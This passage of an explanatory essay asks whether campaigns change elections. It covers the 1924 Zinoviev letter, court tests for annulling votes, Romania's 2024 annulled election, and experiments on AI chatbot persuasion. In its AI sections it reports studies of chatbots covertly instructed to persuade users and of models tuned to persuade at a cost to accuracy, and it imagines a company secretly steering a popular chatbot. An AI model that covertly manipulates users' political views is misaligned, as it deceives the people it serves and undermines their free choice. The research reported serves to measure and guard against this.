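The claim easily passes one hoop test, because the letter reached voters before they voted, through most of the national press. It does much worse on whether Labour was otherwise likely to stay in office. MacDonald's minority government held 191 of the 615 seats and depended on the Liberals. On 8 October, more than two weeks before the letter appeared, Liberals and Conservatives had voted together to defeat the government in the House of Commons, which led to the election.

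The results are awkward for the claim too.

| Party | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 | Share of vote, 1923 | Share of vote, 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 258 | 412 | 38.0% | 46.8% |
| Labour | 191 | 151 | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Liberal | 158 | 40 | 29.7% | 17.8% |

Labour gained about a million votes. If the letter had frightened away large numbers of its supporters, its vote would probably have fallen. If a rise had a 10 percent chance when the letter was decisive and a 50 percent chance when it wasn't, someone who started with even odds should lower the probability that it was decisive to 17 percent. But Labour had 87 more candidates than in 1923, which would have increased its total anyway. Raising the 10 percent to 30 to allow for this brings the probability up to 38 percent. The rise is still evidence that the letter wasn't decisive, but how strong that evidence is depends on a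 judgment about how Labour's vote would have changed without the letter.

A better version of the claim is that the letter may have persuaded anxious Liberal voters to unite behind the Conservatives as the safest barrier against socialism. Labour could then have lost seats because of the letter even while its own vote rose. But the Liberal collapse had other causes, all of which predated the letter. The party was short of money, had over 100 fewer candidates than in 1923, and had annoyed many of its supporters by putting Labour into office. The Conservatives had also dropped the plan for tariffs that had driven voters to the Liberals a year earlier.

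The size of the Conservative victory makes even this version hard to defend. The Conservatives' opponents needed another 105 seats to deny them a majority, so the letter would have to have caused more than two thirds of the Conservatives' 154-seat gain within four days. The Liberals would then have had to support the same government they had just helped to bring down.

Most historians have concluded that Labour would have lost even without the letter. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, reached that view after investigating the affair for the British government in the late 1990s, and she maintained it in a 2018 book. She had access to intelligence files, which helped to show who had handled the letter and how it reached the press but could not show how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret.

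The verdict also covers only which party governed. Labour lost some constituencies narrowly, and the letter may well have decided a few of them. Historians cannot tell which, because there were no polls and there is no record of why people there voted as they did.

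## How courts decide whether a campaign affected a result

A court hearing a challenge to an election usually has only days or weeks, and it must rule without an estimate of how many votes the disputed campaign moved. Election laws therefore specify what judges must find before they can annul a result. These laws differ mainly in how strong a link they require between the wrongdoing and the result.

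### Three legal tests

Some courts ask whether irregularities actually changed the result, which they can answer confidently when the irregularity concerns ballots that can be counted. In a 1973 Greater London Council election in Croydon, officials rejected 44 ballot papers because polling staff had failed to put the official mark on them. The winner's majority was 11, but the runner-up would have won by 7 if the 44 papers had been counted. The Court of Appeal declared the election void in *Morgan v Simpson*.

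Votes changed by a fake video can't be counted this way, so a court applying this test could rarely annul an election over disinformation. Norway's law sets a slightly lower standard, requiring that an effect be more likely than not. The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, places Romania in the same group.

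Under a weaker test, courts decide whether irregularities may have changed the result. In May 2016 Alexander Van der Bellen won Austria's presidential runoff against Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes. Officials in several districts had broken the rules for opening and counting postal votes. Austria's Constitutional Court found no evidence that anyone had tampered with a ballot, but the breaches involved 77,926 votes, more than the margin, so the court ordered a new runoff.

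Tampering could have changed the winner of Austria's annulled 2016 presidential runoff only if someone had switched about 15,400 of the affected ballots, or one in five. The mathematicians Erich Neuwirth and Walter Schachermayer used voting patterns in other districts to estimate the chance of a changed result at less than one in a billion. Van der Bellen won the new runoff by about 348,000 votes. A legal test that asks whether something "may have" changed a result can cover anything from a serious possibility to a merely arithmetical one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tries to exclude merely arithmetical possibilities by requiring "a concrete and not entirely remote possibility" of an effect.

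Some rules let judges annul an election without finding that the misconduct affected the result. In Britain, an election is void if the winner personally committed an illegal practice, which includes knowingly making false statements about an opponent's character. The Labour MP Phil Woolas held his seat by 103 votes in 2010 after publishing leaflets that falsely linked his Liberal Democrat opponent to violent extremists. An election court removed him without having to decide whether the leaflets had changed the result.

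British law makes it harder to annul an election when other people, rather than the winner, broke the rules on the winner's behalf. Their illegal practices must have been so widespread that they "may be reasonably supposed to have affected the result". A court would therefore have to consider whether a foreign group's fake video affected the result, but not if the video came from the candidate.

Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election, which Uhuru Kenyatta had won by 1.4 million votes. The electoral commission had declared the result before receiving all the polling-station forms, and it did not give the court full access to its computer servers. Kenyan law protected an election from annulment if it complied with constitutional principles "or" if the breaches had not affected its result. Four of the six judges held that a serious failure to follow those principles was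 enough for annulment, whatever its effect on the totals.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court was the first in Europe to annul a national election because of an online campaign. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November 2024. A runoff between the top two candidates was due on 8 December.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
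| Călin Georgescu (independent) | 2,120,401 | 22.94% |
| Elena Lasconi (Save Romania Union) | 1,772,500 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu (Social Democratic Party) | 1,769,760 | 19.15% |

The court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified files from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. Voting abroad had already begun, and Romanians there had cast up to 37,000 votes, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute.

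#### What the files alleged

The files concerned persuasion and cyberattacks and contained no allegation that anyone had falsified the count. The domestic intelligence service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in support of Georgescu two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had previously done very little. The service also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election computer systems, and said one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu.

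According to the interior ministry, more than a hundred influencers had taken money to describe an ideal president under the hashtag "balance and uprightness". Their videos named no candidate, but many of the comments recommended Georgescu. The authorities also alleged that TikTok gave Georgescu preferential treatment by failing to label his videos as election material. He had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign.

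The files suggested that a state was involved, and the foreign intelligence service described Russian methods of influence, but the files contained little public evidence connecting Russia to particular accounts or payments. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that they held "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". His criticism applies to the published files and does not rule out evidence that the services kept secret.

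#### Who paid

Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for the influencer campaign. The party had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, who finished fifth, and it denied intending to help Georgescu. The user who had paid TikTok promoters was Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian cryptocurrency entrepreneur, whom prosecutors detained in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters. It is much less clear who ran or paid for the network of 25,000 accounts.

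The Liberal payments weaken the claim that Russia organised everything that helped Georgescu. They do not show how many votes the videos moved, since a viewer would have reacted the same way whoever had paid. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from PISM, another Polish institute, nevertheless called the case proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere, while describing Russian support for Georgescu as only possible.

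### What the judges found

Romania's Constitutional Court concluded that the electoral process had been flawed throughout, according to the European Court of Human Rights' summary in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). The Romanian court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion through social media algorithms, that his material lacked the legally required election labels, and that his declaration of zero spending contradicted the files. It held that this had misled voters, given him an unfair advantage and distorted the free character of the vote.

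*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarizes the ruling and uses "vote rigging" to mean the manipulation of voters, not altered ballots. The judges gave no number of votes and did not explain how they inferred the distortion from the amount of promotion. They also did not find that Georgescu would otherwise have missed the runoff. They referred to national sovereignty but did not explicitly mention foreign influence.

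Romania's presidential election law provides for annulment when fraud could have changed who wins or which candidates reach the runoff, but a candidate has to apply within three days of the vote. The judges did not mention this provision, as the Venice Commission points out. They relied on a broad constitutional clause requiring the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. This let them act after the deadline, and they treated the damage to the process as sufficient to annul the election, much as Kenya's judges had.

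The current president, Nicușor Dan, defends the ruling. His office said in a press release that the court had no need to "sociologically quantify" the campaign's impact (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). It added that the effect was evident because a candidate polling at 3 percent two weeks before the vote had won 23 percent. It also conceded that the court's evidence had been incomplete, but said later checks had confirmed that evidence.

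Georgescu's rise from 3 to 23 percent does not establish whether the campaign changed who reached the runoff. That is an empirical question, separate from the legal question of whether the court had to quantify the effect. Final polls usually miss by about 2 points per candidate, so a 20-point gap is far too large to be ordinary error. Either many voters moved late or the polls badly missed his supporters, and probably both happened. At least one poll in the last week already had him at about 8 percent. Illegal promotion cannot explain the whole rise, because some of his new supporters liked his lawful videos, heard about him from friends or wanted to punish the governing parties.

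The right counterfactual depends on what was illegal. If the offence was unlabelled and undeclared advertising, the comparison is with an election in which the same videos carried labels and Georgescu declared their cost. Many viewers might have responded to those videos in the same way. If the offence was a covert network of fake accounts, the comparison is with an election without that network, in which far fewer people might have seen him.

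### How many votes would have been enough

The official results show how large the effect had to be. Without the illegal promotion, Georgescu would have missed the runoff only if he had finished behind both Lasconi and Ciolacu. Let $G$, $L$ and $C$ be the three candidates' votes and $x$ the number that the promotion brought him. If those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen candidates further down, $x$ must exceed

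$$G - C = 350{,}641 .$$

If they would all have voted for Lasconi or Ciolacu, in the proportions that help both to overtake him, the minimum is

$$\frac{2G - L - C}{3} \approx 232{,}850 .$$

The promotion therefore had to win him between a ninth and a sixth of his votes, or 2.5 to 3.8 percent of all votes cast. If half the voters saw it, it had to persuade 5 to 8 percent of them.

That would be a very large effect for an advertisement in a contest between two famous candidates. It is more plausible here because most voters had barely heard of Georgescu, he had no party, and supporters of other minor candidates could switch to him without changing their political loyalties much. In Russia's 1999 election, access to the NTV channel reduced the vote share of Unity, a new party with few loyal voters, by 8.9 percentage points, though viewers had watched that channel for much longer than two weeks.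 The campaign could have put Georgescu in the runoff, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did.

The contest for second place was far closer. Lasconi beat Ciolacu by 2,740 votes, so a campaign that took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi could have decided who faced Georgescu. The effect could also have worked in the other direction. The annulment came before the runoff, so there was no winner whose victory anyone could attribute to the campaign.

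To narrow these estimates, researchers would need to know which voters saw the illegal material and how they would otherwise have voted. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes why outsiders could not even find out who saw it. Journalists had to collect TikTok data themselves or use third-party tools, and the intelligence agencies did not explain clearly how they had investigated the platform. The promotion also affected TikTok's search suggestions, which sent more users to Georgescu's videos, so counting views of the original posts would miss some of that audience.

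### The Venice Commission's guidance

The president of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may annul an election. In its answer, issued on 27 January 2025, the commission declined to examine the facts of the Romanian case. The title of *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*, by the Romanian rights group APADOR, is therefore an overstatement, though parts of the commission's guidance do raise problems for the court.

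The commission's central criterion is that irregularities "may have affected the outcome". Judges need clearly established facts and "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but requiring proof of an effect would set "too high a hurdle". They may add up many small violations. They must also consider whether annulment would do less harm than letting the flawed result stand. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain why it believes the irregularities may have affected the result.

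For online campaigns, the commission separates what candidates say from how they pay for it. Freedom of expression generally protects political statements, and the commission found it hard to see how campaign messages alone could justify annulment. Hidden funding or unlabelled advertising can justify it if the violation was large enough. A candidate's success on social media is not itself evidence of wrongdoing.

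The commission also advised that affected candidates should be able to present evidence, and that a decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence. Romania released its files shortly before the ruling, but outsiders could not check how the intelligence services had produced them. Georgescu complained that he had been unable to answer the accusations. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application in February 2025. It held that the right to free elections he relied on covers elections to legislatures, and that Romania's president is not part of one. It also rejected his other complaints, without deciding whether he had been able to answer the accusations or making any finding about TikTok or votes.

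### The dispute over annulment without proof

Defenders of the Romanian ruling argue that proof of effect is an impossible demand. The studies that come closest to measuring such effects need a panel survey already under way, platform data and months of analysis. The court had two days between the release of the files and the last day before the runoff. If judges could act only on proof, a campaign could hide its funding and flood a platform with fake accounts, knowing that nobody could show how many votes it had gained. The Venice Commission accepts part of this argument, namely that campaign rules would lose their force if courts could never remedy gross violations.

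Another argument for not requiring proof that an unfair campaign changed the result is that voters and rival candidates are entitled to a fair one. Sports federations apply the same principle when they disqualify an athlete for doping without calculating how many seconds the drug saved, because the other competitors were entitled to a fair race.

Critics reply that disqualifying an athlete punishes the person who cheated, while annulment also cancels the votes of people who did nothing wrong. In Romania, more than nine million people had voted. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview for Novacovici and Hera's *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale* (2026). Lasconi,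 who lost her place in the runoff, has also condemned it. Critics argue that if judges need not connect a violation to the result, they can set aside almost any outcome they find alarming, since few campaigns obey every rule.

Annulment without proof could also reward sabotage. A party that expected to lose could secretly fund illegal promotion for the front-runner, expose it and ask for a new election. There is no evidence that the Liberals intended this, but their payments show that one party's money can end up promoting another candidate.

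The "may have" test is a reasonable compromise, but a court that asks only whether an effect was possible would find it easiest to annul an election when the evidence was poorest. This is because an event with a small expected effect looks more likely to have been decisive when less is known about it.

Judges could reduce this problem without estimating the effect exactly. They could publish the number of votes that would have changed the result, give the evidence on how many people the violations reached, and explain why an effect of that size is or isn't realistic. In Romania, the threshold was 233,000 to 351,000 votes, which could be calculated from the official results. The judges could not have known how many votes the campaign moved, but explaining their reasoning this way would have shown readers of the ruling what they were assuming.

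### The rerun and the investigations

Romania held the election again in May 2025. The electoral bureau had barred Georgescu in March, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. George Simion, a far-right politician who supported him, won the first round on 4 May with 41 percent. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff on 18 May by 53.6 to 46.4 percent.

The rerun cannot show what would have happened in 2024 without the TikTok campaign, because the candidates had changed, voters knew about the allegations, and the annulment had become an issue. Simion won 41 percent in the rerun, slightly more than the 37 percent he and Georgescu had won together in November. This suggests that much of the support for them did not depend on one covert campaign. But anger at the annulment may have increased Simion's vote, so the comparison does not show how much of Georgescu's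 support came from the campaign.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act on 17 December 2024. It cited "serious indications" of foreign interference, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), and set out to examine the platform's advertising policies and recommendation systems. The legal question is whether TikTok did enough to assess and reduce risks to elections. The Commission could find a breach without estimating how many votes the platform's failures changed.

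In the main criminal case against Georgescu, prosecutors accuse him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others of actions against the constitutional order in the days after the annulment. The High Court cleared the case for trial in August 2026, as Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*. Georgescu is also under house arrest in a fraud case, according to Elbers (2026), in *2024*. A verdict in either case would not show whether the TikTok campaign changed the vote.

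Dan has given shifting accounts of what the state knows. In late November 2026 he said that Russian influence was not the reason the court annulled the election, then clarified that Russia might still have tried to manipulate it (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026). He also suggested that a promised report on the annulment might not be published separately. On 3 December he said that the report would describe Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). Two years after the ruling, Romanians still had no full official account of who intervened, how, and on what scale (Adevărul, *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse*, 2026).

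## What experiments on AI persuasion can say about an election

Judges and historians have to guess how people would have voted without a campaign. Researchers who study AI persuasion can instead run experiments on volunteers. They randomly assign some to talk with a chatbot that argues for a political position, then compare their opinions with those of the other volunteers. This gives a good estimate of how much one conversation changes people's views. An election result also depends on how many voters have such a conversation, which most of these experiments don't measure.

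### Why the estimates are precise

In a typical experiment, one group talks with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while a control group chats about something neutral. Random assignment removes confounding, so any later difference in opinion between the groups, beyond sampling error, comes from the persuasion.

These experiments also need far fewer people than polls do. Everyone in the treated group has the conversation, so the average includes few people who never met the message. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 30$ points, then 80 percent power to detect a shift of $\delta = 10$ points requires

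$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 140$$

people in each group, compared with about 39,000 in each of two polls for a 1-point change in a candidate's share.

### Effects on opinions and stated votes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points.

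The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A conversation with the model GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

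In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,000 people took part in the United States. Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The researchers asked how people would vote if the election were held that day.

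| Election | Candidate | Gap in the candidate's support between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each gap compares people whose chatbot argued for the candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival, so it overstates the effect of one conversation compared with none. In the United States, stated support for Harris rose 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and stated support for Trump rose 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

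Newer models are more persuasive, at least relative to campaign advertisements. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found no consistent advantage over video advertisements made by people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with models released later in 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, a conversation with a model raised support by 20 points and a video advertisement raised it by 14.

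AI also persuaded people better than elite debaters did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that it came mainly from the amount of information the AI could supply.

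### Effects on what people do

Voting is an action, and most of these studies measure only opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

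The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few conditions, that experiment could have missed a moderate correlation, but the second experiment gave a similar result. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

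Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the United States. When chatbots argued for a candidate, that candidate's supporters rated themselves 2.4 to 2.6 points more likely to vote, while the stated likelihood among the other side's supporters did not change significantly. A campaign could therefore gain votes from AI without changing anyone's choice of candidate. But signing a petition takes a minute and stating an intention to vote takes no effort, so neither is a reliable measure of turnout.

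A chatbot that only provides information seems to have much less influence on which side people choose. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters BallotBot, a chatbot based on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on how they voted. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models changed opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they discussed a topic naturally.

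### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people from among registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided participants into three groups:

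- One group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers treated one survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a hypothetical referendum. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point (95 percent interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points.

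The covert version had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. It appeared in about 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received a covert argument because of their assignment. Their conversations contained a median of 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

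Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was larger, about 0.1 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opportunity for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, but these people may differ from other users in ways the experiment did not control for.

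Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so a well-known candidate should be harder to attack this way. But they gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a company that accepted a greater risk of discovery could probably shift opinion more. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

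### No experiment yet with recorded votes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomised AI persuasion in a real campaign and measured the effect on official turnout or vote counts. Campaigns already use the technology. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts inviting undecided voters to ask an AI assistant questions. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied, about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but we can't estimate the assistant's effect from her victory because there was no randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts.

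A partner at another company, Vector Political, gave a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The partner also said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. This is lower than the reply rate, perhaps because the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

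Low reply rates make it almost impossible to measure a texting campaign's effect on turnout by randomly choosing whom to text. Suppose 1 percent of the people texted reply, and the conversation raises turnout among them by 5 percentage points. The average effect on everyone texted is then 0.05 points. With turnout near 50 percent, detecting that effect would take about 15.7 million people in each group, far more than live in Wisconsin.

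Researchers could instead wait for people to reply, then randomly connect half of them to a persuasive chatbot and half to one that asks neutral survey questions. With 10,000 replies, they could use public voting records to detect a difference in turnout as small as about 2.8 percentage points. They would still need a survey to measure how many votes moved between candidates, but the participants would be real voters who had chosen to reply during a real campaign.

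### From a conversation to a vote

Researchers who apply a laboratory result to an election have to allow for several differences, the largest of which is attention. Experimenters pay people to talk about politics, while voters mostly use chatbots for other things. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures from its maker, Anthropic, cited by Velez and colleagues. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew survey which found that 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most questions people ask are factual, such as when the election is.

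A shift on an opinion scale also may not change a person's vote. Someone who moves from 90 to 80 on a 100-point scale of preference for Trump will still vote for Trump. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, which might change few votes, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on such a scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, but raised stated votes for Harris by only about 2 points among all participants.

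Effects also fade, by fairly similar amounts in the available studies. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, support for the immigration policy initially rose by about 13 points and was still about 5 points higher after five weeks. Few studies measure opinions in between, so it is unclear how much of an effect remains after three days or a week.

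The other side also campaigns, and Lin and colleagues found that chatbots for either candidate could win support. If one campaign reaches 10 percent of voters and its opponent reaches 8 percent with an equally good chatbot, the net effect is roughly the same as reaching 2 percent unopposed. Voters may also become more wary. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation reduced the AI's effect by about 46 percent.

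People who choose to talk with a political chatbot differ from those whom researchers assign to one. Those who choose to may already support the candidate, or follow politics so closely that they are hard to persuade. Chen and colleagues recruited some people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and their transcripts suggested they were less persuadable or less engaged than the paid survey participants. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the chatbot's effect on the people in the experiment, but it doesn't make them representative of the people a campaign would reach.

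### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues are unusual in estimating what it would cost to get people into a conversation. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person. The cost per persuaded voter is then

$$\text{cost per voter} = \frac{\text{cost of one conversation}}{0.05} .$$

Conversations with unpaid participants recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 each, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering participants a dollar reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter. The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter.

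To compare the chatbot with advertisements, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, to be conservative. They applied no reduction to the chatbot, so the comparison is uneven. With the median figure, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, it would cost between $340 and $530. The estimates therefore don't establish that chatbots are cheaper, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they discuss the study's limits.

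Reach matters even more than price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so if the chatbot talked to all of them, a 5-point effect would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. If all 130 million had the conversation, the same effect would persuade 6.5 million.

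These "votes" are people who changed their minds about a policy. Fewer people would probably change their choice of candidate, at least in the United States.

### The same effect at two levels of reach

In the US presidential experiment, Harris's support was 3.06 points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group, and Trump's was 2.22 points lower. Harris's lead over Trump was therefore 5.28 points larger in the pro-Harris group. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, one conversation moved the lead by half that, 2.64 points, compared with no conversation.

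Now take a state with 3 million voters, about as many as Wisconsin had in 2016. Let $r$ be the share who have the conversation and $f$ the fraction of the effect that remains on election day. The change in the lead, in votes, is

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times r \times 0.0264 \times f .$$

A reasonable low value for $r$ is 0.9 percent, roughly the share who responded to the Wisconsin texts and to the paid Meta advertisement. For a high value, we can suppose half of all voters have the conversation.

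| | Low reach (0.9%) | High reach (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 27,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Change in the lead if the full effect remains | 710 votes | 39,600 votes |
| Change in the lead if a third remains | 240 votes | 13,200 votes |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, although both columns use the same experimental result. The low estimate is about 3 percent of Trump's 22,748-vote margin in Wisconsin in 2016. The high estimate exceeds that margin, but only if the conversations take place shortly before the vote. For the full effect to match the margin, about 29 percent of voters would need to have the conversation.

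Eight percent of adults used a chatbot for election information. If all those chatbots had argued for the same candidate, the change would have been about 6,300 votes. No campaign has that much control over chatbots, but a company that runs a popular one might.

Such a company would not need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Suppose half the state's voters used a chatbot with covert instructions, and its effect was the 1 point that Velez and colleagues estimated for their imaginary referendum. That would switch 15,000 votes and change the lead by 30,000, also more than Wisconsin's margin. But the interval around that estimate runs from a loss of 48,000 votes to a gain of 111,000, and the referendum concerned an issue on which opinions are unusually easy to change. The experiment shows a small effect per user, but it can't rule out a decisive effect when so many voters use the chatbot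 and the race is so close.

### Simulated populations

Some researchers try to study reach and persuasion together by simulating an entire society. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs influence campaigns on an artificial social network with up to 100,000 AI agents. Most agents represent ordinary users. Others pose as them but work for the campaign, following guidance from a hidden manager.

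When a campaign agent publishes a post, the network's rules determine who can see it. If a simulated user sees it, a language model assesses its content, and a fixed rule determines how far that user's views move. The researchers then repeat the simulation without the campaign agents. They use "directional lift" to mean the extra movement towards the campaign's goal when the agents are present. If average trust in some source rises from 50 to 56 with the campaign and from 50 to 52 without it, the lift is 4 points.

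A simulation can supply the counterfactual that a real election lacks. Researchers can also trace every exposure and change one assumption at a time, such as how the feed ranks posts. That could help them learn which kinds of network let a campaign spread furthest and which data a platform would have to release for anyone to detect it.

The simulation's weakness is its rule for turning an exposure into a change of view. As in election forecasters' simulations, the researchers have to supply the effect themselves, so adding more agents provides no new evidence about people. Olejnik and colleagues state that the measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion" and leave that to later validation. The persuasion experiments could supply more realistic values, but it would still be uncertain how much attention people give messages when they aren't paid to read them, and how quickly the effects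 fade.

### Conversations and fake recordings

A persuasive conversation with a chatbot works differently from a fake recording. The chatbot needs several minutes of a voter's attention, and it persuades by making many claims and answering objections. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the claims in their 2025 experiments as accurate. A fake recording makes one false claim, which people may accept because they seem to be hearing it for themselves. It can spread through news reports to people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, and a quick denial can weaken its effect.

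Experiments on AI conversations are weak evidence about the effect of an apparent confession in a candidate's own voice. The finding that conversations persuade more than written messages doesn't mean that they persuade more than such a confession. The experiments also reveal little about the power of lies. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to properly test whether lies make a model more persuasive.

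The two can also combine, as they did in Texas when chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. A voter who doubted the video might have believed a chatbot that presented the accusation as fact. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to know how many Texas voters asked about Talarico while the chatbots were still repeating the accusation, and what those voters already believed.

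## Forecasting and documenting harm without proof of a changed result

Governments and AI companies have to plan for AI persuasion without knowing whether it has ever changed an election result. Nobody could score a forecast of whether it will change one, because the answer depends on how the vote would have gone without the disinformation.

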